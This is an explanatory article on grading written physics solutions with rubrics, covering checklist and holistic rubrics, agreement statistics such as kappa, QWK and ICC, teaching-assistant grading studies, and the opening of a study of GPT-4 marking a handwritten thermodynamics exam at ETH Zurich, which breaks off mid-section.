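# Rubric grading of written physics and science solutions, and the reliability of automated graders

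## How rubrics score written solutions and how agreement between graders is measured

A rubric is a written list of criteria for marking a solution and the points each is worth. Physics teachers and examiners rely on rubrics because the final answer is a poor guide to the quality of the working. A student can choose the right principle, set up the equations correctly and then drop a factor of two, and most markers think that work deserves partial credit. Examination boards publish rubrics as marking schemes, and olympiad organisers write a new one for every problem. In recent years, researchers have also begun using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to mark solutions against rubrics.

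Researchers usually judge an automated grader by comparing its marks with human ones. Close agreement may show that the model can tell good reasoning from bad, but that depends on what the rubric rewards, how consistently people apply it, and which statistic the researchers report.

### One mechanics problem, two rubrics

In a problem from a first-year course, a block starts from rest and slides down a smooth ramp, dropping 0.80 m. It then slides onto a level floor where the coefficient of friction is 0.25. Using g = 10 m/s², students must find (a) the block's speed at the bottom of the ramp and (b) the distance it slides along the floor before stopping.

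Energy conservation, mgh = ½mv², gives v = 4.0 m/s. On the floor the friction force μmg slows the block at μg = 2.5 m/s², so v² = 2μgd and d = 3.2 m.

Suppose a student writes mgh = mv², leaving out the half, and gets 2.8 m/s. For part (b), the student correctly writes the friction force as μmg and uses v² = 2μgd, but puts in 2.8 m/s and gets 1.6 m. Both answers are wrong even though nearly all of the physics is right.

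A checklist rubric consists of small, specific items, each of which the grader awards or withholds on visible evidence. (Many writers call it an analytic rubric.) One for this problem might look like this:

| Item, one point each | This solution |
|---|---|
| 1. Equates the potential energy lost on the ramp with the kinetic energy gained | 1 |
| 2. Writes both energies correctly | 0 |
| 3. Gives the speed as 4.0 m/s, with its unit | 0 |
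| 4. Writes the friction force as μmg | 1 |
| 5. Links friction to the stopping distance by a valid equation | 1 |
| 6. Gives a distance, with its unit, that follows from the speed found in (a) | 1 |

The solution earns four of six points as partial credit, which is given for correct steps in a solution that is incomplete or ends in a wrong answer. Item 6 deals with a carried-forward error, an early mistake that the grader penalises once, while later steps that follow correctly from it still earn points. If item 6 had read "gives the distance as 3.2 m", the score would drop to three. A grader who checked only the two answers would give the solution no points.

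A holistic rubric has levels that describe the overall quality of a response, or of one broad skill across the whole response. Here is one with five levels:

- 4: correct physics throughout, correctly carried out
- 3: the right principles throughout, with a slip in the execution
- 2: the right principles for part of the problem, or a serious error in using one
- 1: some relevant physics, but no workable plan
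- 0: nothing relevant

A grader who takes the missing factor of ½ in the block solution for a careless slip gives it a 3, while one who thinks the student does not know the formula for kinetic energy gives it a 2. Both marks are defensible because the written solution does not show which reading is right. *Scoring with Rubrics*, an online chapter on AI grading from medical education, identifies such borderline cases as the main drawback of holistic rubrics, which are otherwise quick to use. It also criticizes checklists, on the grounds that a tally of separate elements is a weak basis for claims about how well someone reasons.

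Checklists still involve judgement, but much of it moves into the rules that come with them, which can be very detailed. The marking principles in the Scottish Qualifications Authority's *Physics* (2022) give a standard calculation three marks: one for an appropriate relationship, one for substituting the numbers and one for the final answer with its unit. In one example, a resistor has 7.5 V across it and 1.5 A through it, so its resistance is 5.0 Ω. A student who answers 4.0 Ω earns two marks if they write V = IR and substitute correctly, one if they write only V = IR, and none if they show no working. A student who writes only "5.0 Ω" earns all three, despite showing no reasoning, because markers treat the missing steps as implied.

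The Scottish principles define an appropriate relationship as one that could lead to the correct final answer. The block student's equation, mgh = mv², could not lead to that answer, so under a strict reading the student would lose the one point earned for part (a) on the checklist above.

Examiners also differ over carried-forward errors, mostly over when to stop giving credit for work that follows from one. College Board's *AP Physics C* (2018) scoring guidelines, for the American Advanced Placement examinations, generally avoid penalising an error twice, so a student who correctly uses a wrong answer from part (a) in part (b) usually gets full credit for part (b). The guidelines make an exception for results the student should have recognised as absurd, such as a speed faster than light. In a question about colliding carts, one point goes to any student who correctly substitutes the impulse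 from part (a) into the next equation. *Marking*, a sheet of general rules for Physics Olympiad markers, also penalises a wrong number only once if the later work is coherent. However, a final formula with the wrong dimensions scores zero, and so does every later answer built on it. If the block student had written mgh = mv, whose two sides have different units, the answer to part (b) would also have scored zero under those rules.

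Carried-forward marking makes extra work for the grader. To award item 6, the grader has to redo part (b) with 2.8 m/s and check that the answer is 1.6 m. A grader who only compares the solution with an answer key will withhold the point every time.

### What an automated grader receives and returns

An automated grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model that receives a solution, usually with a rubric or reference solution, and returns points. The prompt typically contains the problem, the rubric, the student's solution as text or an image, and instructions about the format of the reply. For the block problem, the instructions might specify a 0 or 1 for each of the six items, with a sentence of justification. A short program then extracts the numbers from the reply and adds them up.

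To build older scoring software, specialists at testing companies such as ETS designed measurable features of a response by hand and combined them in a statistical model that predicted human ratings (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024, *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*). A prompted language model, by contrast, has no explicit link to human ratings unless somebody trains it further on scored responses. Users can also put a few scored examples into the prompt. The model can give the same solution different marks on different runs, and a setting called temperature changes how much its replies vary. Casabianca and colleagues therefore want evidence that the scores are reproducible over time, in addition to everything they would require from the older software.

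*Scoring with Rubrics* recommends splitting a long rubric into sections and having the language model judge each element of a holistic rubric separately, though newer reasoning models handle long rubrics better. Language models are good at recognising the same content in different words, but they have more difficulty judging overall quality, which depends on expertise that the rubric's author has mostly not written down. Examples of work at each level can supply some of that expertise.

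### Agreement on single items

Researchers evaluate an automated grader by comparing its scores with reference scores, which are the scores humans gave the same work. They use the same statistics to compare two human graders. These statistics measure inter-rater reliability, the degree to which different graders give the same work the same score, but each captures only part of it.

The simplest is exact agreement, the number of identical decisions divided by the number of decisions. Suppose two graders judge 100 checklist items:

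| | B awards | B withholds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A awards | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| A withholds | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 70 + 10 = 80 items, or 80%. But both award most points, so they would often agree even if neither read the solutions. If A awarded 82% of items at random and B awarded 78% at random, they would both award 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.640 of the items and both withhold 0.18 × 0.22 = 0.040, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.68.

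Cohen's kappa takes this into account. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

and here κ = (0.80 − 0.679) / (1 − 0.679), which is about 0.38. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The weakness that kappa exposes is easy to see in the table. On 30 items at least one grader found something to withhold, and on only 10 of those did the other grader agree.

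A grader who awarded every point without reading anything would agree with A on 82% of the items, more than B does, but would have a kappa of zero. The University of York's statistics notes, *Measurement in Health and Disease*, make the same argument with an observer who always answers "no" and still reaches 80% agreement with a colleague.

Kappa has a problem of its own, which the York notes work through algebraically. Let each of two graders be right with probability q on every item, independently, and let p be the share of items that truly deserve the point. Then

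κ = p(1 − p) / ( q(1 − q)/(1 − 2q)² + p(1 − p) )

If two graders each mark an item correctly with probability q = 0.9, independently of each other, they agree on 82% of items regardless of p, the share of items that deserve the point. But kappa is 0.64 when half the items deserve the point and 0.39 when nine in ten do, even though the graders are equally accurate in both cases. Kappas from an easy classroom test and an olympiad are therefore not directly comparable, and a low kappa does not by itself show that the grading was careless.

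### Agreement on marks

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which is fine for items worth one point. For a solution marked out of ten it is too crude: 7 against 8 is a near miss and 1 against 9 is a serious conflict. Weighted kappa gives each pair of marks i and j a weight wᵢⱼ that grows with the distance between them. If oᵢⱼ is the observed share of responses with that pair of marks, and eᵢⱼ the share expected by chance,

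κw = 1 − Σwᵢⱼoᵢⱼ / Σwᵢⱼeᵢⱼ

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) weights each disagreement by (i − j)², so a gap of four marks counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. The choice of weights can change the result a great deal. In an example from the University of York notes, a doctor and a health visitor each rated the health of 366 patients on a four-level scale. For these ratings, plain kappa is 0.13, weights proportional to the gap give 0.23, and quadratic weights give 0.35. On a yes-or-no item, only one gap is possible, so QWK is the same as plain kappa.

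Two other measures work directly on the differences between marks. Let xᵢ be the grader's mark for response i and yᵢ the reference score, over n responses:

Mean absolute error (MAE) = Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ| / n

Average bias = Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ) / n

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between two graders' marks, regardless of direction. Average bias keeps the direction, so it shows whether one grader is harsher or more lenient overall, but positive and negative gaps cancel out. Researchers often divide MAE by the marks available so that they can compare a three-mark question with a twenty-mark one.

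Correlations measure something else again. Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the two sets of marks divided by the product of their standard deviations, r = cov(x, y) / (SDx · SDy), and it measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks instead of marks. Without ties, and with dᵢ for the difference between the two ranks of response i,

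ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's correlation is the usual measure of rank-order agreement, the degree to which two graders put responses in the same order of quality. It does not change if one grader lowers every score by five marks.

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, give an example in which a grader matches the distribution of the reference marks but reverses the ranking. Five essays have reference marks of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and the grader gives them 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12. The mean is still 16 and the spread is unchanged, so comparing only the distributions would show a perfect match. The rank differences are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, and their squares add up to 40, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 240/120 = −1.

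Two more graders are useful to compare with that one. The first gives every essay 16 without reading it, and the second ranks the essays perfectly but scores each one five marks too low.

| Grader | Marks returned | Average bias | MAE | Spearman | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 | 0 | 4.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Same mark for all | 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 0 | 2.4 | undefined | 0 |
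| Harsh by five | 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | −5 | 5.0 | 1 | 0.39 |

The grader who never read the essays has the lowest MAE of the three, and the only grader who can tell a good essay from a bad one has the highest. A small MAE therefore means little unless it is compared with the MAE of a constant guess. This problem also occurs in practice. On student essays, Yeadon and colleagues got automated graders to match the average human mark closely, but the graders hardly agreed with how humans ranked the essays.

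Rank correlations from small samples are also imprecise. With 55 scripts, an observed Spearman correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.52, and frequent ties make fine distinctions even harder.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, starts from a model of where marks come from. The mark that grader j gives to response i is

xᵢⱼ = μ + sᵢ + rⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall mean, sᵢ is how far the response lies above or below it, rⱼ is the grader's general leniency, and eᵢⱼ is whatever remains. The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses and not from the graders. With σ²s, σ²r and σ²e for the variances of the three parts,

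ICC for one grader = σ²s / (σ²s + σ²r + σ²e)

ICC for the average of k graders = σ²s / (σ²s + (σ²r + σ²e)/k)

If the responses account for 60% of the variance in scores, the intraclass correlation is 0.60 for a single grader and 0.86 for the average of four graders. The average is more reliable because the graders' errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown correction makes the same kind of conversion. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, advise researchers to report the form that matches actual use, which is the single-grader figure if one person will mark each script.

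Koo and Li count ten forms of the ICC, and the other choice that matters here is between absolute agreement and consistency. The formulas above are for absolute agreement. The consistency ICC omits the leniency term σ²r, so a constant difference between graders does not lower it. For the harsh grader in the table and the reference, the consistency ICC is 1. The absolute-agreement ICC is 0.44, because the estimated variance is 10 between responses and 12.5 between graders. An ICC of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports which form it used.

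Like kappa, the ICC depends on who took the test. Suppose grader effects and leftover error together have a variance of 4. In a mixed class whose true scores have a variance of 16, the ICC is 16/20 = 0.80. Among olympiad finalists of similar strength, whose true scores have a variance of 4, the ICC is 4/8 = 0.50, even with the same graders making the same errors.

### Reliability, validity and a noisy reference

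These statistics all measure consistency between sets of marks. They don't measure validity, which is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is meant to measure. Two graders who awarded one point per equation would agree perfectly, but their marks would be useless as a measure of reasoning. Every trained marker will give the bare "5.0 Ω" in the Scottish example three marks, even though the answer doesn't show how the student reached it. An automated grader that returns the same mark on a hundred runs has also shown only that it is consistent.

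Agreement with human graders is some evidence of validity, provided the humans are measuring the right thing. Yeadon and colleagues use "validity" only to mean agreement with the human reference, and say that their analysis does not independently establish what either the human or the AI marks measure.

The reference score has errors in it too, and they put a limit on what agreement can show. The limit is easy to derive. Write H for one human's mark and T for the average mark that a response would get from a very large panel of such humans. Testing specialists call T the true score. For machine marks M, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, give a relation that rearranges to

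cor(M, H) = cor(M, T) × √cor(H₁, H₂)

where H₁ and H₂ are the marks of two humans on the same work. The relation assumes that the graders' errors are independent. Since cor(M, T) cannot exceed 1, the machine's correlation with one human cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between two humans. If two humans correlate at 0.50, a machine that predicted the panel's verdict perfectly would reach only 0.71 against either of them. Averaging four such humans into the reference would raise the ceiling to 0.89.

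By the same relation, the popular claim that a model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other sets a low standard when people agree poorly. If humans correlate at 0.50 with each other and the model correlates at 0.50 with the humans, the claim is true, but cor(M, T) is 0.71, so the model's marks account for only half the variance in the panel's verdict.

T is still only the average score a large panel would give, so the correction does not show how well a grader judges the quality of the reasoning. Averaging cancels the graders' independent errors but not the errors they share. If every human marker is slightly too generous to long, confident solutions, T will be too high for those solutions, and a model with the same bias will appear more accurate because of it.

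### Acceptance rules and verbal labels

Testing organisations have to decide at some point whether an automated grader is good enough to use. The best-known numerical rules go back to Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. As Casabianca and colleagues summarise them in their 2023 memorandum, there are three conditions:

- QWK or correlation between machine and human marks should be at least 0.70.
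- Machine–human QWK should fall short of human–human QWK by less than 0.10.
- The difference between the machine's mean and the human mean should be less than 0.15 standard deviations.

A partial rationale for the 0.70 threshold is that its square is about 0.5, so the scoring model accounts for roughly half of the variance in the scores and the rest is error. This doesn't explain why half should be enough. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 marks, predicting a human mark from a machine score that correlates with it at 0.70 leaves a typical error of about 7 marks. That may be tolerable for practice homework, but it looks much too large for deciding who gets a degree.

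A fixed threshold can also be too strict. The two graders' scores in the 100-item table correlate at 0.38, which limits any automated grader's correlation with either of them to about 0.62. No automated grader could therefore meet the first condition with either grader as the reference.

ETS researchers have promoted an alternative that allows for error in the human marks, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error:

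PRMSE = 1 − E(M − T)² / var(T)

where E stands for the average over responses. It shows how much better the machine's score predicts the true score than a constant guess at the mean would. Casabianca and colleagues report one test item with a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference in means, comfortably inside the usual limits, and a PRMSE of only 0.25. They had no accepted threshold for PRMSE to apply, and part of the purpose of their study was to look for one.

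Williamson and colleagues intended agreement to be considered alongside four other kinds of evidence in their framework: the fit between the scoring method and the purpose of the test, relations with independent measures of the same ability, stability across tasks and test forms, and the consequences for test takers, including particular groups. Papers that use the 0.70 threshold often omit these four, perhaps because none is expressed as a single number.

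The verbal labels for kappa have even less justification. The common set comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*: below 0 is poor, up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They introduced the labels to discuss one example, in which two neurologists classified patients by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was, and they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* also presents another scheme, which replaces "substantial" with "good" and "slight" with "poor", and adds that what counts as good agreement depends on the use of the assessment. Because kappa depends on the mix of responses, the labels do too. The two graders who were each right nine times in ten had a kappa of 0.64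 on one set of items and 0.39 on another, so this scale would label their agreement "substantial" on the first set and "fair" on the second.

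## The Minnesota problem-solving rubric and teaching assistants who grade with rubrics

Exam marks are hard to compare as measures of physics problem solving because each problem has its own marking scheme, and graders tend to give a lot of credit for a right answer even when the reasoning is incomplete. Researchers who want to know whether a new way of teaching has improved students' problem solving need a measure that works on any problem. *Assessing student written problem solutions* (Docktor, Dornfeld and colleagues, 2016) presents a rubric for this purpose, the Minnesota Assessment of Problem Solving. The rubric is intended for researchers and course designers, not for assigning grades.

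### The five categories

| Category | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Useful Description | How the student organises the information in the problem, in a sketch, symbols or words |
| Physics Approach | The choice of concepts and principles, such as conservation of energy |
| Specific Application of Physics | How the student applies those principles to this particular situation |
| Mathematical Procedures | The algebra, calculus and other mathematics |
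| Logical Progression | Whether the solution moves coherently towards its goal and is consistent with itself |

Raters score each category from 0 to 5. A 5 means the work is complete and appropriate, and a 4 means it has minor omissions or errors. A 3 means parts of the work are missing or wrong, a 2 means most of it is, and a 1 means all of it is. A 0 means the student needed the category but showed no evidence of it. Each category works as a small holistic rubric for one broad skill. Words like "minor" and "most" are deliberately vague, because an error that is minor at the start of a high-school course may be major at the end of a university one.

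The rubric also has two codes for "not applicable". NA(problem) is for a skill that the problem did not call for, such as drawing a diagram when the question supplies one. NA(solver) is for a step that the student may have taken without writing it down, as experts often do. Neither code affects the total, which is the average of the numerical scores as a percentage of 5.

In one training example, students had to find the electric field that accelerates carbon monoxide ions from rest to 8 × 10⁴ m/s over 0.8 m. One student made no drawing but applied conservation of energy correctly, mistakenly moved a factor of 2 from the denominator to the numerator, and used the molecular mass without explaining why. Docktor and colleagues scored this solution NA(solver), 5, 5, 4 and 4, or 90%. Another student drew the field in the wrong direction, added a magnetic field that was not in the problem, and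 wrote down equations that happened to contain the right symbols. They scored this solution 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, or 48%.

The student in the previous section's block problem who left the ½ out of the kinetic energy scored four out of six on the checklist but would do much better on this rubric. Raters judge later work by whether it is consistent with an earlier error, so the missing ½ would lower only one category, probably to 4 or 3, and the total would be 90% or more. Raters might disagree about whether to lower Specific Application, because the student used a wrong formula, or Mathematical Procedures, because the student miswrote the right one.

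### Evidence that the scores measure problem solving

Written work may not show what a student was thinking, so Docktor and colleagues interviewed eight students from a mechanics course about problems they had just solved. Half of the 549 passages in the transcripts fell under one of the five categories. One of the researchers then scored each solution twice, first from the written solution alone and then with the recorded explanation. The two sets of scores were nearly identical. One student's wrong reasoning had not shown on paper, so one score was a point too high, and three students had an NA(solver) where their explanations would have earned a 5. The same person did both scorings, and eight students is very few, but these students' written work seems to have been a fair guide to their thinking.

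The researchers also compared rubric scores with the grades that teaching assistants who had never seen the rubric gave to 918 solutions of eight exam problems. Spearman's correlation was 0.82 overall and between 0.75 and 0.96 on individual problems. Specific Application scores correlated most strongly with the grades, at 0.80, and Useful Description scores least, at 0.55. It is unclear how much this supports the rubric. Docktor and colleagues argue in the same paper that grades are a doubtful measure of expert problem solving because graders put so much weight on correctness. The high correlation could mean that the rubric scores also largely reflect correctness.

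A third comparison used 159 solutions by instructors, some from a textbook's solution manual and some handwritten. More than 97% of their category scores were either the maximum or "not applicable", whereas student scores covered the whole range. The scorer was not blind to which solutions came from instructors. The textbook solutions gave little explicit reasoning, so their writers would have scored as novices if the rubric penalised every unwritten step, which NA(solver) prevents.

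### Agreement before and after training

The best agreement was between a graduate student who had helped develop the rubric and an experienced high-school physics teacher. They independently scored 20 solutions to an exam problem, discussed their interpretations until they reached a consensus, and then moved on to the next problem, covering eight problems over a month. Their QWK rose from 0.52 on the first problem to 0.79 on the eighth, but dipped to 0.57 on the fifth, where the teacher several times gave a 0 or NA(solver) and the graduate student gave a numerical score. When they rescored the first problem at the end, their QWK was 0.94, but they had already agreed on scores for those same 20 solutions a month earlier. The values of 0.74 to 0.79 on the last three problems better indicate how well they would agree on new solutions.

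Docktor and colleagues also tested people who had no contact with the developers. Eight experienced teaching assistants, in two groups, scored eight solutions each. They then read the developers' scores and reasons for three of those solutions, rescored the other five and scored five new ones. In a later study with revised materials, 19 first-year assistants each spent about half an hour reading instructions and five scored examples and marking two solutions. The table compares their scores with the developers'.

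| Raters | Exact agreement | Within one level | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, mechanics, before training | 28% | 74% | not reported |
| Experienced, mechanics, after training | 44% | 85% | 0.41 |
| Experienced, electricity and magnetism, before training | 41% | 81% | not reported |
| Experienced, electricity and magnetism, after training | 45% | 88% | 0.43 |
| First-year, after a short session | 37% | 77% | 0.32 |

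Some of the early disagreement was leniency. Before training, 40% of the mechanics group's scores were one level above the developers' and 6% were one level below. The written examples reduced this imbalance to 29% above and 12% below.

Agreement within one level is not hard to achieve on a six-level scale. The first-year assistants reached 77% by that measure, but their kappa was only 0.32. They did best on Specific Application (0.46) and Physics Approach (0.40). On Logical Progression (0.17) and Mathematical Procedures (0.04), their agreement with the developers was statistically indistinguishable from chance. These figures are imprecise because each person scored only two solutions. Still, Logical Progression is the category closest to the quality of reasoning, and it was among the hardest to score consistently. Docktor and colleagues consider this level of agreement good enough for finding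 a class's difficulties, but not for research. It also looks too low for grading individual students.

In *Reliability and Validity of an Introductory Physics Problem-Solving Grading Rubric*, Rodenhausen and Moore (2022) adapted the approach for grading. Their eight criteria, worth up to two points each, include steps that instructors want students to practise even though experts may skip them, such as defining every variable and finishing the algebra before putting in numbers. After about four hours of training, two undergraduate assistants scored 166 homework solutions from a class of 32. Their scores were closely correlated (R² = 0.98), but one assistant consistently gave higher marks.

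Most of that difference came from a single criterion, "Reflection", for which students write a short comment on whether their answer is reasonable. The assistants were unsure what it was supposed to measure, and agreement improved a great deal when the researchers left it out. Rodenhausen and Moore point out that instructors often value this part of problem solving, and they chose to keep working on the criterion's wording. They also warn that two raters' scores for one solution can differ by as much as 15%. If that means 15% of the 16 points available, it is 2.4 points, slightly more than the standard deviation of all the scores. One of the assistants regraded 25 solutions six months later, and the new scores were within 6% of the original ones.

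Graders can agree more closely when the scale is shorter and the training longer. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks*, Beckman, Burke and colleagues (2024) used rubrics with three levels: incorrect, partially correct and essentially correct. In an earlier study with these rubrics, pairs of trained graders reached QWKs of 0.79 to 0.83. When one grader rescored responses he had marked seven years earlier, his new scores agreed with his old ones at 0.88, which Beckman and colleagues suggest as a rough upper limit for human graders on these tasks.

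Their own study followed four undergraduates. The students began grading with only a model solution and the group's discussion of it, as student graders often do. Over the next few days they watched a training webinar, wrote rubrics in pairs and graded with each other's rubrics. They used the expert rubric at the end of the week and again ten weeks later, on the same 63 sets of responses. With this preparation, the undergraduates reached and kept substantial agreement with the instructor.

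Agreement can be much lower in ordinary courses. A review passage in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) describes an engineering course in which undergraduate assistants, using mostly four-level criteria, agreed with the course leader 49.4% of the time. It also describes four undergraduate assistants whose grades for physics lab reports did not correlate with trained raters' later assessments.

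### Rubrics for a single problem

The Minnesota raters spent much of their discussion deciding what each score level meant for the problem in front of them. A problem-specific rubric defines this in advance. *Identifying Differences In Diagnostic Skills Between Physics Students* (Mason, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) uses a rubric with general categories for physics, presentation and algebra, but with rows written for one problem, in which a girl sits on a scale in a roller-coaster car and students have to find the reading at the top of a bump. Separate rows cover invoking and applying conservation of energy, and invoking and applying Newton's second law in circular motion. Two researchers separately graded about ten students, discussed the criteria, and found that they could agree to within at least 80%. They eventually stopped scoring the row for justifying the use of conservation of energy,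 because students hardly ever wrote a justification.

Agreement was higher still on proofs by induction, which all have much the same structure. For *Measuring the Impact of Distractors on Student Learning Gains* (2023), four of its authors scored 20 student proofs on seven categories, each worth up to two points. Their agreement was 0.88 by Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance.

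The closest agreement came from a rubric under which graders ignore students' working. *Rubric Design for Separating the Roles of Open-Ended Assessments* (Doughty and Caballero, 2014) describes the marking of the Colorado Classical Mechanics/Math Methods Instrument, a written test for more advanced physics students. An earlier Colorado test, on electrostatics, used one rubric both to score answers and to classify students' difficulties, and graders needed a lot of training to use it consistently. Instructors wanted something quicker, so the researchers separated scoring from classifying difficulties.

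In their example, a particle moves along the x-axis between two objects that attract it, one at x = 0 and the other at x = 10. The first force is proportional to the square of the distance and the second is inversely proportional to the distance. Students have to write the equation of motion, which is

m d²x/dt² = −cx² + k/(10 − x)

The correct equation earns four points. Graders take off half a point for a missing mass, one point for a missing constant, and one point for each error in a distance or sign. Any other kind of answer gets zero. Three untrained graders gave the same score to 24 of 25 answers, with a kappa of 0.95.

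The scores can be an odd measure of reasoning. A student who writes k/x for the second force, missing that the two distances are different, gets three points out of four, while a student who writes both forces correctly but never combines them into a differential equation gets zero. This is why Doughty and Caballero have a second rubric, which trained researchers use to sort errors by the step at which they occur. Under that rubric, the student with two correct forces is classified as able to turn a description into mathematics but having trouble with the last step. Doughty and Caballero report the near-perfect kappa only for the scoring rubric.

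### What teaching assistants did with a rubric

Marshman, Sayer and colleagues (2021), in *The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices*, found that graders do not always accept the rubric, although all the studies above assume that they do and only have to learn to apply it. They asked 15 first-year physics teaching assistants to grade two solutions to a problem about a stone whirling on a string. Both gave the correct force, 1292 N. One had a diagram, named the principles and justified its steps, but it also contained two mistakes that cancelled out. The other was three lines without explanation, all of which also appeared in the longer solution.

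The assistants first graded the solutions out of ten as they saw fit. After a class discussion, they regraded them with a rubric that gives 2 points for describing the problem, 2.5 for stating and justifying principles, 3 for applying them correctly, 1 for mathematics and 1.5 for evaluating the answer. At the end of the semester they graded once more without the rubric. The table gives their average scores for a quiz, with standard deviations in brackets, and the scores the researchers agreed on.

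| Solution | No rubric | With rubric | Researchers, with rubric | End of semester, no rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | 7.9 (1.2) | 8.0 (0.7) | 6.5 | 8.2 (1.6) |
| Brief | 7.1 (2.7) | 6.1 (1.7) | 4.0 | 7.7 (3.1) |

Without a rubric, seven assistants preferred the explained solution, six preferred the brief one and two gave them equal marks. With the rubric, the assistants agreed more with each other, and the standard deviations shrank by about 40%. But their average for the brief solution was still two points above the researchers' score. Averaging the marks of more assistants would not have closed that gap, because it came from a judgement that most of them shared. There was no control group, and the class discussion may have narrowed the spread as much as the rubric did.

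*Physics graduate teaching assistants' beliefs about a grading rubric* (Yerushalmi, Sayer and colleagues, 2017) reports how the same 15 assistants scored each item. For the brief solution, 73% gave credit for stating useful principles and 60% for justifying them, although the solution did neither. If everyone who gave credit for an item gave full credit, these two items account for about 1.7 points of the 2.1-point difference between the assistants' and researchers' scores. There was little disagreement on the more visible items, and every assistant saw that the brief solution had no diagram.

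The assistants' comments suggest that they understood the rubric but disagreed with it. In their written answers, 73% said it would encourage good habits and 40% said it would make grading fairer or more consistent. But 53% said it was inflexible or that they were uncomfortable taking points off a correct answer. One assumed that a student under time pressure had done part of the work in his head: "I'm sure that he did the right thing for the quiz." Another had usually written brief solutions himself and felt he could tell what such students meant. Several said their own teachers had rarely penalised them for leaving out the reasoning.

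Yerushalmi and colleagues describe this as a question of who carries the burden of proof. They think students should have to show that they understand, while many of the assistants gave students the benefit of the doubt. The assistants' position has some support. Scottish examiners give full marks for a bare "5.0 Ω", and a Minnesota rater could have used NA(solver) for some of the missing steps. In the Minnesota interviews, three students turned out to have done work they had not written down.

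The charitable reading can miss mistakes that a brief solution hides. The assistants also graded two solutions to the roller-coaster problem, and the brief one had the force equation the wrong way round. With the student's numbers, that equation gives 898 N, but the student wrote the correct answer, 180 N, so a grader who checked only the answer would have missed the error. One assistant told Marshman and colleagues that he had become more suspicious of short solutions after teaching students who could write down the right equation without knowing what it meant.

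The researchers who developed the rubric agreed with each other far better than the assistants agreed with them. Yerushalmi and colleagues report inter-rater reliability above 90% among themselves, apparently meaning simple percentage agreement, and Marshman and colleagues report that four of them were initially within one point of each other on every total score. The researchers had written the rubric together and revised it many times, so they shared a view of what should count as a justification. Their agreement shows that people with that view can apply the rubric consistently, but not that someone without it would give the same scores from the wording alone.

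This group of assistants was not unusual. Yerushalmi, Marshman and colleagues (2016), in *Grading Practices and Considerations of Graduate Students*, studied 43 assistants and found that, when grading a quiz, most noticed the features of expert problem solving in a solution but did not grade on them. Marshman, Maries and colleagues (2016), in *From Instructional Goals to Grading Practices*, report that almost all of the assistants said grading should help students learn from their mistakes, but most graded mainly on correctness. Henderson, Marshman and colleagues (2017), in *Graduate teaching assistants use different criteria when grading*, found that assistants expected and rewarded reasoning more often in quantum mechanics than in introductory physics, perhaps partly because they thought the introductory problems were too easy to need explaining.

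### General and specific rubrics

With a general rubric, researchers can compare a class's choice of principles in kinematics with its choice of principles in energy problems, or one year's students with the next. The Colorado deductions don't allow this because they are specific to one question. But Docktor and colleagues caution against using Minnesota scores to compare the students of different instructors unless several raters with experience of the different courses have first established that they agree. The two raters with the highest kappas had also worked out criteria for each problem as they went along, so in practice they were using problem-specific rubrics, agreed mostly in conversation.

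Writing those criteria down leaves graders less to interpret, but someone has to write them anew for every problem and foresee what students will write. The Colorado graders give no credit for unforeseen types of answer, which is consistent but sometimes unfair. Detailed wording also does little when graders reject the principle behind it, as most of the 15 assistants did when they gave points for a missing justification.

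An automated grader usually has only the written rubric and perhaps a few scored examples. The first-year teaching assistants in Minnesota had roughly the same material, and they reached a kappa of 0.32.

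## A handwritten thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich, graded by GPT-4

An automated grader of handwritten work must read the page and then apply a rubric, and it can make mistakes at either step. In *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*, Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024) carried out an early test on a real high-stakes exam. Kortemeyer had previously tried AI grading on artificial solutions, and the AI's grades explained 84% of the variance in human grades. Those solutions were typed and fully explained, whereas real students' solutions are much shorter and much messier.

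Of the 434 engineering students who sat the exam at ETH Zurich, 252 agreed to take part in the study. The exam's four problems were about a chemical reactor, an aircraft engine, a gas cylinder and a freeze-dryer, and students needed 26 of the 65 points to pass. Two teaching assistants graded every problem, giving points for individual steps. Kortemeyer and colleagues used these points as reference scores but did not report how closely the assistants agreed with each other, so the highest agreement GPT-4 could be expected to reach is unknown.

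### From the scan to a grade

Students brought their own paper and crossed out mistakes in permanent pen, and nobody asked them to write differently for GPT-4. After scanning the exams, the researchers manually removed names and letterheads, sorted the pages and turned some of them upright.

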